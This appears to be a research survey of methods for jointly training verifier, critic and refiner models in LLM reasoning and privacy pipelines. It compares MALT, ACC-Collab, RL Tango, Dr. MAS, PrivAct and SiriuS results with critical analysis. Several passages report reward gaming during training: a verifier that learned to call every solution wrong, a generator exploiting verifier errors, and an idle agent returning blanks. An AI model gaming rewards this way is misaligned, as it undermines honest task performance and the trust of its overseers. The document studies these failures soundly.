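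The final model wrote and checked proofs. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 reports on each, then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. These results come from the complete system using a great deal of computing, so they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed. The Putnam took place before the model's release, so its problems could have appeared in the training data.

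### A verifier with tools

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) got good results in *AgentV-RL* while rewarding only the verdict, which seems to conflict with the evidence from STV and *Critique-RL*. Their verifier checks each solution in two directions. The forward check follows the argument from the problem to the answer, and the backward check starts from the answer and tests whether the problem's conditions support it. In each direction, the verifier plans its steps, works through them, and gives a verdict. It can run Python as it works.

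The researchers trained a single model, Qwen3-4B, to do both checks. It first learned to imitate 15,000 examples, filtered to exclude wrong verdicts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it with +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. In use, the system accepts a solution only if it passes both checks. Otherwise, it calls the verifier again to write advice for the generator, Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights stay fixed throughout.

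The table compares this verifier with the original Qwen3-4B after one revision. Gaokao2023 contains questions from China's university entrance exam. The rates are again converted from shares of all problems.

| Benchmark and verifier | Accuracy | Repair rate | Breakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaokao2023, original | 64.9% | 50% | 9% |
| Gaokao2023, trained | 75.6% | 64% | 5% |
| GSM8K, original | 90.9% | 58% | 1.1% |
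| GSM8K, trained | 94.6% | 75% | 0.6% |

The trained verifier repaired more drafts and broke fewer than the original. On MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, accuracy also rose from 80.0% to 84.2%. However, the reported repairs and breakages on this subset imply that draft accuracy before revision was 47.0% for the original verifier and 43.2% for the trained one, although the researchers say both received the same drafts.

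A verdict reward may have been enough because the imitation stage had already taught the verifier to check a solution step by step, Python could expose errors in calculation, and a separate call wrote the advice. The verifier may also have been better at mathematics than the generator. Even before training, its critiques raised accuracy on Gaokao2023 from about 37% to 65%. In Wu and Raghunathan's main experiment, the verifier and generator were the same model, so the verifier had no such advantage.

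The comparison also changes more than the training, because the original Qwen3-4B checked each solution in one pass without tools. A separate experiment, in which the verifier chose the best of 128 solutions, gives some idea of what the tools contributed. On MATH500, the original verifier chose correctly 72.4% of the time. The two-way verifier scored 77.4% without Python and 79.0% with it, so most of the gain did not depend on running code.

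The extra checking more than tripled the verifier's token use, from 2,560 to 8,349 per solution, and raised the average time from 119 to 323 seconds. Most of the benefit came in the first round. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 94.1% in the second round and stayed there in the third, so the later rounds used more compute with no net gain in correct answers.

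## How are the components trained together?

When several components learn together, the pipeline usually gets a score only for its final answer, so researchers have to divide the credit among the components. A right answer can come about in several ways. The draft may have been right from the start, the critique may have exposed a real error, or the refiner may have ignored a bad critique.

The simplest solution is to give every component the same reward, but *MarsRL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can reward components incorrectly. If a draft is right, the verifier reports a nonexistent error, and the refiner's new version is also right, the shared reward makes such false alarms more likely. Conversely, an accurate critique can go unrewarded because the refiner failed to use it. A shared reward can also encourage free-riding, because a component that adds nothing still benefits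 when the others succeed (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*).

### Scoring every branch of a tree

Motwani and colleagues estimate each component's contribution by sampling many versions of the same run. For each training question, the generator writes three drafts, the verifier writes three critiques of each draft, and the refiner writes three revisions from each critique. This produces 27 paths from the question to a final answer. At this stage, the same Llama 3.1 8B model plays all three roles and has not yet been trained for any of them.

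A revision has a value of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The values then pass back up the tree as averages:

V(critique) = average value of its three revisions

V(draft) = average value of its three critiques

An output counts as good if its value is above 0.5 and bad otherwise. The table shows an invented example in which 11 of the 27 paths end in a correct answer.

| Draft | Right revisions from each critique | Critique values | Draft value | Draft label |
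|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 0 | 1, 0.67, 0 | 0.56 | Good |
| B | 1, 0, 1 | 0.33, 0, 0.33 | 0.22 | Bad |
| C | 2, 2, 0 | 0.67, 0.67, 0 | 0.44 | Bad |

Each role gets different training data from this tree:

- **Generator:** draft A becomes an example to imitate.
- **Verifier:** each pair contains a good and a bad critique of the same draft. Drafts A and C supply two pairs each. Draft B supplies none, because all its critiques are bad.
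- **Refiner:** each pair contains a right and a wrong revision based on the same critique. A critique with one or two right revisions supplies two pairs, so the tree supplies ten.

Both critiques in a pair have the same input, so the verifier learns which one was more useful, and the difficulty of the draft doesn't affect the comparison.

The values measure an output's usefulness to the whole pipeline, which can differ from its correctness. A wrong draft gets a high value if the other components usually repair it, and so does a false alarm if the refiner usually ignores it. The tree therefore reduces the problem that Liu and colleagues describe but doesn't remove it.

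Three samples also give a rough estimate. A critique that leads to a right revision 40% of the time would still count as good in about 35% of cases, because at least two of its three revisions would be right. Motwani and colleagues chose the 0.5 cut-off as a compromise, since raising it would leave fewer mislabelled examples but also fewer examples overall.

The researchers then fine-tune a separate copy of the model for each role on its good outputs. The verifier and refiner also go through DPO, which minimises

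−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))]),

averaged over the pairs. Here x is the input, y⁺ and y⁻ are the better and worse outputs, π is the model in training and π₀ is the fixed copy it started from. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the fixed copy. The generator skips this stage because DPO lowered its MATH score from 52.25% to 51.25%. Llama had probably already had similar training as a generator.

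In one example problem, Billy has two sisters and twice as many brothers, and he shares 12 sodas equally among his siblings. The draft answer counted only four siblings and gave each of them three sodas. Before training, the verifier repeated the division and praised the answer. After training, it reread the question, counted four brothers and two sisters, and corrected the answer to two sodas each.

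### What the tree added

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Method | Calls per question | MATH | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 1 | 49.50% | 74.50% | 84.25% |
| Untrained pipeline | 3 | 51.75% | 77.50% | 84.75% |
| Trained pipeline | 3 | 52.25% | 77.50% | 83.50% |
| Debate among three models | 9 | 52.00% | 71.25% | 86.75% |
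| Untrained pipeline, vote over three runs | 9 | 53.50% | 79.00% | 87.00% |
| Pipeline trained on good outputs only, vote | 9 | 53.75% | 76.00% | 86.75% |
| Trained pipeline, vote over three runs | 9 | 57.25% | 81.50% | 90.50% |

The main reported gain on MATH, from 49.50% to 57.25%, comes from comparing a single model call with a pipeline that uses nine. When the trained and untrained pipelines both vote over three runs, training adds 3.75 points on MATH, 2.5 on CommonsenseQA and 3.5 on GSM8K. Without voting, training adds half a point on MATH, makes no difference on CommonsenseQA, and lowers the GSM8K score. Motwani and colleagues say that the trained models sometimes hallucinate, and that voting filters out these errors. Training on good outputs alone did little, so the gain seems to depend on showing the verifier and refiner bad outputs as well.

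These figures are averages over four random subsets of the test questions, and the standard deviations for the two voting pipelines range from 1.5 to 4 points. Every average is a multiple of 0.25, which would fit subsets of 100 questions each. The gains are all in the same direction, but none is large compared with this variation.

Two further tests produced larger gains. The first used GSM-Symbolic P1, which rewrites GSM8K problems with new details and an extra clause. Components trained on GSM8K scored 84.75% on these problems with voting, compared with 75.25% for the untrained pipeline and 88.25% for the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. The second used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model without instruction training. The pipeline's GSM8K score rose from 60.50% to 71.00% even without voting. However, preference training of the generator alone reached 68.75%, so better drafts may account for much of the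 improvement.

Motwani and colleagues also replaced one trained component at a time with an untrained one. All these scores use voting.

| Components trained | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.00% | 79.00% | 53.50% |
| Verifier and refiner | 87.00% | 78.75% | 54.25% |
| Generator and refiner | 85.75% | 76.75% | 54.50% |
| Generator and verifier | 86.25% | 75.50% | 55.25% |
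| All three | 90.50% | 81.50% | 57.25% |

Training the verifier and refiner made almost no difference when the generator was untrained, and leaving any one of the three components untrained removed most or all of the gain from training them all. The components did not learn to work with one another, so that cannot explain the pattern. Each one's training examples came from untrained partners, which means the verifier and refiner had been trained on exactly the kind of drafts that an untrained generator writes. Given the small samples, chance may explain much of the pattern.

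Removing a role altogether gives clearer evidence that the critique matters. On GSM8K, the trained generator scored 84.75% both alone and when the refiner revised its drafts without a critique. It scored 88.75% with the verifier and 90.50% with both. But on CommonsenseQA, adding only the verifier or only the refiner lowered the score.

Cheng and colleagues later used the same kind of tree to train PrivAct.

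### Training in turns

MALT builds its tree once, from untrained models, so its values become outdated as the components change. *ACC-Collab* (Estornell, Ton and colleagues, 2024) instead trains two models in turns. The "actor" writes and revises the answer, so it is both generator and refiner, and the "critic" is the verifier. The critic trains first, while the actor stays fixed. The actor then trains to get the best results with the new critic, and the cycle can repeat.

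A conversation runs for five rounds, so an early message can affect the answer long after it appears. Estornell and colleagues define the value of a message z, on a task x, as

r(z) = P(the final answer is right | x, z).

A partial-trajectory reward scores a conversation that is still in progress. Its value is estimated by running one more round from that point several times and counting how often the answer is right. Looking only one round ahead reduces computation but can miss effects that appear later.

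Difficult questions can also leave MALT without training pairs, because its tree produces none when every path fails. Estornell and colleagues avoid this by generating three versions of each message: an ordinary one, one prompted with the right answer, and one prompted with a wrong answer. They compare the ordinary message with each of the other two and keep a pair only if the values differ by at least a set threshold.

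For example, suppose an ordinary critique leads to a right answer in 40% of the trial continuations, a critique steered towards the right answer does so in 70%, and one steered away from it does so in 35%. With a threshold of 20 percentage points, the ordinary critique and the one steered towards the right answer become a training pair, with the steered critique as the better output. The ordinary critique and the one steered away from the right answer differ by only 5 points, so that pair is dropped.

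The trained models must then write such messages without seeing the answer. Estornell and colleagues use the prompt to steer the messages because they want them to be different enough to teach the model something but similar enough for it to learn from.

The table shows accuracy after five rounds for six of the 15 model-benchmark combinations, followed by the average for all 15. MMLU covers many academic subjects, ARC and BBH test reasoning, and SCIQ covers science.

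| Model and benchmark | Untrained debate | Actor trained | Critic trained | Both trained | Both, second cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, BoolQ | 81.1% | 86.7% | 83.4% | 88.7% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3, MMLU | 63.5% | 65.1% | 65.0% | 64.4% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3, ARC | 87.4% | 88.5% | 86.6% | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| Mistral, BBH | 46.2% | 49.3% | 51.8% | 51.9% | 60.1% |
| Gemma-2, MMLU | 57.8% | 51.9% | 56.6% | 51.0% | 55.5% |
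| Gemma-2, SCIQ | 90.3% | 92.3% | 91.2% | 91.8% | 90.9% |
| Average of all 15 | 71.9% | 75.1% | 74.2% | 75.6% | 76.9% |

Training both the actor and the critic beat the better of the two single-component versions in nine of the 15 combinations, but the gain was at least one point in only three. Adding a trained critic to a trained actor raised the score by half a point on average. The untrained baseline is a debate among several models, so the table doesn't show how an untrained actor and critic would have done.

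The worst result was for Gemma-2 on MMLU, where accuracy fell by almost seven points from the untrained debate. Training only the critic lowered accuracy by about one point, so most of the drop came when the actor was trained too. A second cycle raised accuracy in nine combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in six. Estornell and colleagues therefore set aside some questions to test whether further training is making the actor and critic worse.

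Untrained critics agreed too readily with wrong answers, as the untrained verifier did in the example of Billy's sodas, so the actor had no reason to revise them. Trained critics disagreed more often and in more detail. The actor's messages looked much the same after training but were more accurate. On BoolQ, the first answers, which are given before the critic contributes, also improved, so part of the gain did not come from collaboration.

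All these tests used question-answering tasks and models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and each pair was trained and tested on the same benchmark. It isn't known whether a trained pair would do well on a new kind of task.

### Learning at the same time

Reinforcement learning can alternate between updating the components much more quickly. *RL Tango* (2025) first trains the verifier alone for 40 updates, then updates the generator three times for every verifier update. The verifier labels each step of a solution and then gives a verdict on the whole. Its reward depends mainly on whether that verdict is right, and to a lesser extent on whether its output follows the required format.

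The generator learns from both the answer key and the verifier. For each problem, it writes several solutions, and the system calculates each one's "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes solutions with positive advantages more likely. *RL Tango* combines two such quantities:

A = (1 − α)A_answer + αA_steps.

The first comes from the answer key and the second from the verifier's step labels. In the main experiment, α starts at 0.1 and shrinks to 0.001, so the verifier has the most influence early on and the generator has less chance to exploit the verifier's mistakes later.

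Early in training, each component can slow the other's learning. Most of the first solutions are wrong, so a verifier can score well by labeling every solution incorrect, and in early trials it quickly learned to do so. Its step labels then gave the generator no useful guidance. The remedy is to weight each kind of solution, right or wrong, in inverse proportion to the square root of its frequency, so that the rarer kind counts more. If 90 solutions are wrong and 10 are right, each right one counts three times as much as each wrong one.

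The generator trained with a verifier averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for one trained without a verifier for the same number of generator updates. On MATH-500, it matched the ordinary method's 200-update result after 60 updates. Including the verifier's own updates raises the 60 to about 120, and the verifier's checks take further computation. At test time the generator answers alone in a single attempt, so these gains come from training with a verifier, not from revising outputs before release.

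*RL Tango* also tests keeping either the generator or the verifier fixed, using the simple task of joining the last letters of a list of words. With a fixed generator, the verifier soon stopped improving because it received no new kinds of solution. With a fixed verifier that was untrained and often wrong, the generator made no progress for 20 updates and ended up performing worse than one trained without a verifier. Wu and Raghunathan's generator improved with a fixed verifier that had already been trained, so a fixed verifier's accuracy may matter more than whether it is fixed.

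### Separate rewards for each role

Liu and colleagues train all three roles of a pipeline modelled on Huang and Yang's, and avoid the false-alarm problem by scoring each output directly. The generator and refiner get a reward when their own answers match the reference, and the verifier gets one when its verdict is right. A verifier that rejects a correct draft therefore gets no reward, whatever the refiner does next. This method scores the verifier's verdict but still doesn't grade its critique.

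The table shows average accuracy over 32 runs for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 on two sets of competition problems. All the roles share the same weights, so training on one role's outputs can affect the other roles.

| Outputs used for training | AIME 2025, draft | AIME 2025, pipeline | BeyondAIME, draft | BeyondAIME, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 85.6% | 64.9% | 63.3% |
| Generator's | 89.5% | 90.8% | 67.3% | 66.0% |
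| Verifier's and refiner's | 90.4% | 91.7% | 69.0% | 71.1% |
| All three | 91.1% | 93.3% | 70.2% | 73.8% |

Before training, the pipeline made the drafts slightly worse. After training on all three roles, it improved them by 2.2 points on AIME 2025 and 3.6 on BeyondAIME. Training on the verifier's and refiner's outputs also improved the drafts more than training on the drafts themselves. The average draft grew from 19,000 to 28,000 tokens, although the model had not trained on drafts. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to reason for longer when checking and then did the same when solving problems.

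The verifier's training examples also needed balancing, but in the opposite direction from *RL Tango*. Liu and colleagues' model already solved most problems, so wrong drafts were scarce. They got the best results when they favoured wrong answers as examples for the verifier and correctly identified errors as examples for the refiner.

The trained verifier and refiner also worked with drafts from other models. They raised DeepSeek V3.1-Think's score on AIME 2025 from 86.2% to 91.2%, while that model's own untrained pipeline reached 88.3%. But the method needs a task that divides cleanly into stages, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes. It also needs a reference answer for scoring both the draft and the revision, which an email like John's doesn't have.

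### How one component's learning disrupts another's

Training one component changes the conditions in which the others learn. When the generator changes, the verifier has to judge a new mix of drafts, and when the verifier changes, the refiner receives different drafts. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), can make this problem worse. GRPO calculates advantages as described above. In a pipeline, it usually compares every component's reward with the same average, taken over all runs on a question.

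This suits a component that takes part in every run, but a refiner often works only on the difficult ones. Suppose seven of eight runs end in a right answer, and the refiner takes part in two runs, one right and one wrong. The average across all eight runs is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The refiner's success therefore has an advantage of about +0.4 and its failure about −2.6, so the failure counts seven times as much. If the system used only the refiner's two runs, the advantages would be +1 and −1.

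Feng and colleagues derive how much this mismatch enlarges the updates. Apart from a correction term that they find is usually small, it multiplies the average squared size of component k's update by

(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²)/σ².

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over all runs, and μₖ and σₖ are the same quantities for the steps where component k was active. In the example the factor is about 3.6. It grows when a component's mean reward is further from the overall mean, or when its rewards vary more. Very large updates can undo earlier learning, and the other components then have to adjust to the sudden change.

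They fix this by calculating each component's advantage from its own mean and standard deviation, which makes the factor 1. They tested the method on a solver and verifier for mathematics, and on a three-part search system in which a verifier decides whether to look for more evidence or have another agent write the answer. In some tests the components shared one model, and in others each had its own copy.

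| Task and model | One agent | Shared model, GRPO | Shared model, Dr. MAS | Separate models, GRPO | Separate models, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 55.9% | 56.8% | 59.0% | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 57.8% | 62.3% | 58.1% | 60.7% |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5% | 34.8% | 36.7% | 34.5% | 36.9% |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | 42.1% | 41.5% | 42.5% | 28.0% | 43.8% |

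Joint training scored only 28.0% when the search agent's updates became so large that the calculation broke down and the system learned not to search at all. Correcting only the mean raised the score to 39.1%, correcting only the standard deviation raised it to 42.9%, and correcting both raised it to 43.8%.

Feng and colleagues report overall relative gains of 5.6% in mathematics and 15.2% in search, or about 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points. Without the failed run, the average gain in search falls to about 1.8 points. The largest search system beat a single trained agent by less than two points, so stable training doesn't guarantee that using several agents is worthwhile.

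Dr. MAS keeps the updates a suitable size, but it doesn't determine which components deserve credit for the result. Every component in a run receives the same reward, so the verifier is still rewarded for a false alarm if the final answer is right. Feng and colleagues list credit assignment among the problems they have not solved.

### Components that stop contributing

A shared reward can also result in one component doing almost nothing. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, a system in which one agent plans and another carries out the reasoning. After joint training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank or copied the plan. The system's score on MATH500 fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after.

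Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to a formula that averages the training signal over the number of turns. Each turn has a weight of one half in a two-turn conversation and one quarter in a four-turn conversation. If both end in a right answer, training reinforces each turn of the shorter one more strongly, and conversations with an idle agent tend to be short. A prompt against trivial replies raised the score to 75.6%. The full method, which also removes the averaging and rewards turns that influence later ones, raised it to 78.4%. ReMA has no verifier or refiner, but a similar bias in a checking loop would favour a verifier that accepts drafts early.

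Another way to discourage idle components is to ask what would have happened without them. Li and colleagues apply this to a "thinker" that writes preliminary reasoning and a "solver" that gives the answer. The thinker's credit is

Δ = R(with the thinker) − R(solver alone),

so it earns nothing when the solver would have succeeded anyway. Compared with a shared reward under GRPO, this raised MATH500 scores by 1.0 to 2.2 points for all four models tested. Results elsewhere were mixed. On AMC23, a small set of competition problems, the score rose by 15 points for one model and fell by 12.5 for another. The method also used extra calls that the comparison did not equalise.

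The same calculation would need no extra run in a verifier-and-refiner pipeline, because the draft is what the system would have released without a second pass. The verifier and refiner would jointly receive +1 when the revision corrected a wrong answer, −1 when it made a right answer wrong, and 0 when it didn't change whether the answer was correct. The false alarm in Liu and colleagues' example would therefore receive 0. Splitting this reward between them would still require something like MALT's tree or a separate reward for the verifier's verdict.

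## When is it worth fine-tuning both the verifier and the refiner?

Fine-tuning both components takes more resources than fine-tuning one, so it is worthwhile only if the second adds something the first can't. Cheng and colleagues tested this by leaving the generator untrained and fine-tuning only the verifier, only the refiner, or both. As in John's email, the task was to write a useful message without telling the recipient something they shouldn't know.

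### How PrivAct scores a reply

Cheng and colleagues trained on 394 of the 493 PrivacyLens cases. For each case, an untrained model wrote four drafts, four critiques of each draft and four revisions from each critique, giving 64 final replies. As in MALT, scores then pass back up the tree, and DPO trains the verifier and the refiner on pairs of good and bad outputs. Cheng and colleagues count a score of at least 0.5 as good.

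A language-model judge supplies two numbers for each final reply. L is the share of the sensitive facts that the reply reveals, and H is its helpfulness from 0 to 1. The reward is

R = −min(L^α + H^β + b₁, 1) if L > 0,

R = b₂ + (1 − b₂)H^β if L = 0.

In the main experiments α = 0.5, β = 2 and b₁ = 0, while b₂ varied.

Suppose John's notes contain four private facts about Emily, and the judge rates two replies "good", which is two out of three for helpfulness. One reply reveals a single fact, so L = 0.25 and its reward is −(0.5 + 0.44) = −0.94. The other reveals nothing and, with b₂ = 0.3, earns 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.44 = 0.61. If the first reply had been useless, it would have scored −0.5, so helpfulness lowers the score of any reply that leaks. The components therefore can't earn reward by trading a small leak for a more useful message.

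Since DPO uses only the good and bad labels, b₂ mainly sets how helpful a leak-free reply must be to be labeled good. The evaluation graded helpfulness as "poor", "unsatisfactory", "good" or "excellent". If the training judge used the same grades, only an "excellent" leak-free reply would pass at b₂ = 0. A "good" one would also pass at 0.3, an "unsatisfactory" one at 0.45, and even a "poor" one at 0.5. The results for Llama 3.1 8B follow this order, with the leak rate falling from 12.1% to 9.6%, 6.3% and 4.5% across those four settings, and helpfulness falling from 0.82 to 0.78, 0.74 and 0.64.

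### What tuning both achieved

Cheng and colleagues tested the system on the remaining 99 cases, with ten replies to each. The table shows the share of replies that leaked, followed by average helpfulness. In the last three columns, both the verifier and the refiner are fine-tuned.

| Model | Untreated | Privacy prompt | 1-2-3 Check | b₂ = 0 | b₂ = 0.3 | b₂ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% / 0.71 | 9.5% / 0.69 | 21.1% / 0.83 | 12.1% / 0.82 | 9.6% / 0.78 | 6.3% / 0.74 |
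| Mistral 7B | 20.0% / 0.84 | 17.3% / 0.83 | 23.7% / 0.87 | 9.4% / 0.86 | 11.4% / 0.86 | 9.4% / 0.83 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13.9% / 0.86 | 11.8% / 0.86 | 16.7% / 0.87 | 13.2% / 0.87 | 13.3% / 0.88 | 11.7% / 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12.0% / 0.40 | 10.5% / 0.41 | 17.0% / 0.41 | 12.0% / 0.44 | 10.7% / 0.43 | 10.5% / 0.43 |

The main reported result is a 12.32-point reduction in leaks for Mistral at b₂ = 0.3 compared with 1-2-3 Check. But 1-2-3 Check leaked more than the untreated system with all four models, so it is a weak baseline. Compared with the untreated system, the same Mistral setting reduced leaks by 8.6 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three settings reduced leaks by 3.4 points, from 9.7% to 6.3%, while b₂ = 0 increased them to 12.1%.

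For the two smallest models, a paragraph in the prompt asking for discretion did about as well as training. With Qwen3 4B, the leak rate was 11.8% with the prompt and 11.7% with the best trained pair, and helpfulness was almost the same.

Cheng and colleagues compared versions with one or both components tuned, and report that tuning both gave the best tradeoffs between privacy and helpfulness. No version with one tuned component had both fewer leaks and more helpful replies than the best versions with two, though one could still leak less if it was also less helpful. They show the results only as plots without error bars, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

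### How far to trust the result

The test set has only 99 cases, so small changes look large. For Llama 3.1 8B, the leak rate fell from 9.7% to 6.3%, which is a drop from 96 to 62 leaking replies out of 990 (ten per case). The number of cases with at least one leak fell from 41 to 32.

The results at different settings of b₂ also suggest that performance varies from one training run to another. The refiner's labels should be the same at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, because a good reply passes and an unsatisfactory one fails at all three settings. Yet the leak rates were 12.1%, 9.6% and 8.1%. The verifier's labels depend on averages and could differ between these settings, which might explain the change. Otherwise, chance moved the leak rate by 4 points, more than the 3.4-point improvement over the untreated system. Cheng and colleagues don't report repeated training runs that would settle this.

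The judge, Mistral 7B, adds more uncertainty. It had agreed with human annotators on 92% of leak judgments in earlier tests, but an 8% error rate is about as large as the leak rates it was measuring. Its agreement with people on helpfulness was only moderate. The paper doesn't name a different judge for training, so the components may have learned this judge's preferences.

Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the same replies. It flagged more leaks than the original judge in every setting, but the best Llama 3.1 8B setting still leaked less than the untreated system (9.9% against 13.5%). The two judges' helpfulness scores differed sharply for the Mistral setting behind the main reported result. Training raised helpfulness from 0.84 to 0.86 according to the original judge, but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.47 according to GPT-4o. Privacy improved in that setting under both judges, but GPT-4o's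 scores don't support the claim that training preserved helpfulness.

The benefits of training transferred unevenly to the ConfAIde benchmark, on which Cheng and colleagues ran each trained verifier and refiner alone. Error rates on meeting summaries fell for all eight trained models, by 0.5 to 27 points. Error rates on lists of action items fell for two models, rose for three and stayed the same for three.

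Mistral improved the most, but its results need checking. On all seven measures of secret-keeping between individuals, the trained Mistral refiner scored within 0.4 points of untrained Llama 3.1 8B. This may be a coincidence, but it could also mean that someone ran the wrong model.

### Comparing the studies

*SiriuS* (2025) shows more clearly how the components depend on one another, because it reports results for partly trained systems. The task is answering questions about medical research. An actor writes and rewrites the answer, and the verifier's job is split between a judge, which gives the verdict, and a critic, which explains what is wrong. The table shows accuracy on 500 questions.

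| Agents fine-tuned | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 58.2% |
| Judge and critic | 49.0% | 54.4% |
| Actor and critic | 40.2% | 59.4% |
| Actor and judge | 50.4% | 64.2% |
| All three | 50.6% | 66.8% |

The trained judge mattered more than the trained critic. Removing the trained judge lowered accuracy by 10.4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7.4 for GPT-4o mini, while removing the trained critic lowered it by 0.2 and 2.6 points. Partial training was also sometimes worse than no training, by 7.4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo when only the judge was untrained and by 3.8 points for GPT-4o mini when only the actor was untrained.

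The next table compares these results with those of the other studies. Gains are in percentage points over the same system with untrained components, except for Estornell and colleagues, whose baseline is a debate among untrained models.

| Work | Task | Is the refiner also the generator? | Verifier only | Refiner only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Messages with private facts | No | Plotted only | Plotted only | 3.4 fewer leaks |
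| Motwani and colleagues | MATH, with voting | No | Not tested | Not tested | 0.75, or 3.75 with a trained generator |
| Estornell and colleagues | Question answering, average of 15 tests | Yes | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| *SiriuS*, GPT-4o mini | Medical questions | Yes | −3.8 | Not tested | 8.6 |
| *SiriuS*, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Medical questions | Yes | 1.4 | Not tested | 3.0 |
| Wu and Raghunathan | Difficult mathematics | Yes | Plotted only | 9.0 | 12.9 |
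| *RefCritic*, Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | Yes | 6.7 | Not tested | Not tested |

Fine-tuning both the verifier and the refiner outperformed fine-tuning only one in every study that reports results for both approaches. The gain over the best single-component result ranges from about half a point to more than 12 points, and the smallest gain comes from the broadest set of tests.

"Refiner only" means different things in different rows. In Cheng and colleagues' system, the refiner writes only the final version, so training it leaves the drafts unchanged. In four of the other studies, the model that revises also writes the draft, so training it can improve the first answer before any checking. Wu and Raghunathan's generator gained 9.0 points from training with its own critiques, and 6.1 of those points were already present in its first drafts.

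Even a separate refiner may not learn to use critiques. In *PrivAct*, the refiner sees the user's request and the earlier records as well as the critique, and during training it revised every draft. It could therefore learn to remove private facts without using the verifier's critique. Running the trained refiner without a critique would test this, but Cheng and colleagues don't report that comparison.

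The term "verifier only" is similarly ambiguous. Xi and colleagues kept the generator fixed while they trained the verifier, but in their preliminary experiments they had already trained that generator to revise faithfully from critiques. Training the verifier might have helped much less if the generator had not followed critiques.

### When each component is the limit

The share of flawed outputs that the pipeline fixes is the share the verifier detects multiplied by the share of those that the refiner repairs. Looking at detection and repair separately, as we did earlier, therefore shows when fine-tuning a second component should help.

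If the verifier catches 90% of the errors and the refiner fixes 30% of those, the repair rate is 27%. A perfect verifier would raise it only to 30%, while doubling the refiner's success rate would raise it to 54%. If the verifier caught 30% and the refiner fixed 90%, improving the verifier would help more, so the weaker component is the one to train.

Now suppose the verifier catches 30% of errors and the refiner fixes 30% of those it receives, so the pipeline repairs 9% of all errors. Doubling either rate adds 9 percentage points to the repair rate, but doubling both adds 27, because the refiner receives more errors and fixes a larger share of them. Tuning both is most worthwhile in cases like this, where both rates start low.

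For breakage, by contrast, improving the second component helps less than improving the first. If the verifier wrongly flags 20% of right drafts and the refiner damages 40% of those, the breakage rate is 8%. Halving either share cuts the rate by four points, to 4%, and halving the other cuts it by only two more, to 2%. The case for tuning both is therefore strongest when many drafts are wrong. With a strong generator, where the main danger is breaking good drafts, one careful component may be enough.

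These calculations lead to three rules:

- **Tune the verifier** when errors go unnoticed, or when its critiques are too vague or mistaken to act on. In John's case, it approves the email that names Emily.
- **Tune the refiner** when it ignores or misapplies good critiques. For example, the verifier objects to the details of Emily's treatment, and the refiner changes her name to "a client" but keeps the rest.
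- **Tune both** when fixing either one alone would leave most errors in place.

In a study of small models by Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, Gemma-7B gained 11.1 points from combining perfect verdicts with a trained refiner, but little from either alone.

Some refiners need no training. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025), a trained critic comments on an agent's proposed action and the model then revises it. Training the revision step as well improved results only marginally and took far more computation, so the final method leaves it out, although the paper notes that harder tasks may need it. By contrast, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) lists as a limitation that its method trains only the critic and doesn't teach the actor to use critiques better.

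### A test to run before training

Developers can find the weak component by replacing parts of the verifier's report with perfect ones. The test needs a sample of drafts whose correctness is known:

1. Run the pipeline as it is and record its accuracy.
2. Replace the verifier's verdicts with the true ones, but keep its critiques. If it wrote no critique of a wrong draft, ask it for one.
3. Replace the critiques too, using ones written by an expert or by a model that can see a reference answer.

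The rise at step 2 measures the loss from bad verdicts, and the further rise at step 3 measures the loss from bad critiques. Any errors that remain after step 3 are ones the refiner did not fix even with perfect feedback. The table shows four hypothetical pipelines, each with drafts that are right half the time.

| Current accuracy | Perfect verdicts | Perfect verdicts and critiques | What to tune |
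|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 80% | 82% | Verifier, for verdicts |
| 57% | 60% | 85% | Verifier, for critiques |
| 57% | 60% | 62% | Refiner |
| 57% | 70% | 75% | Both |

Wu and Raghunathan ran part of this test when they fixed the verdicts and varied the critiques.

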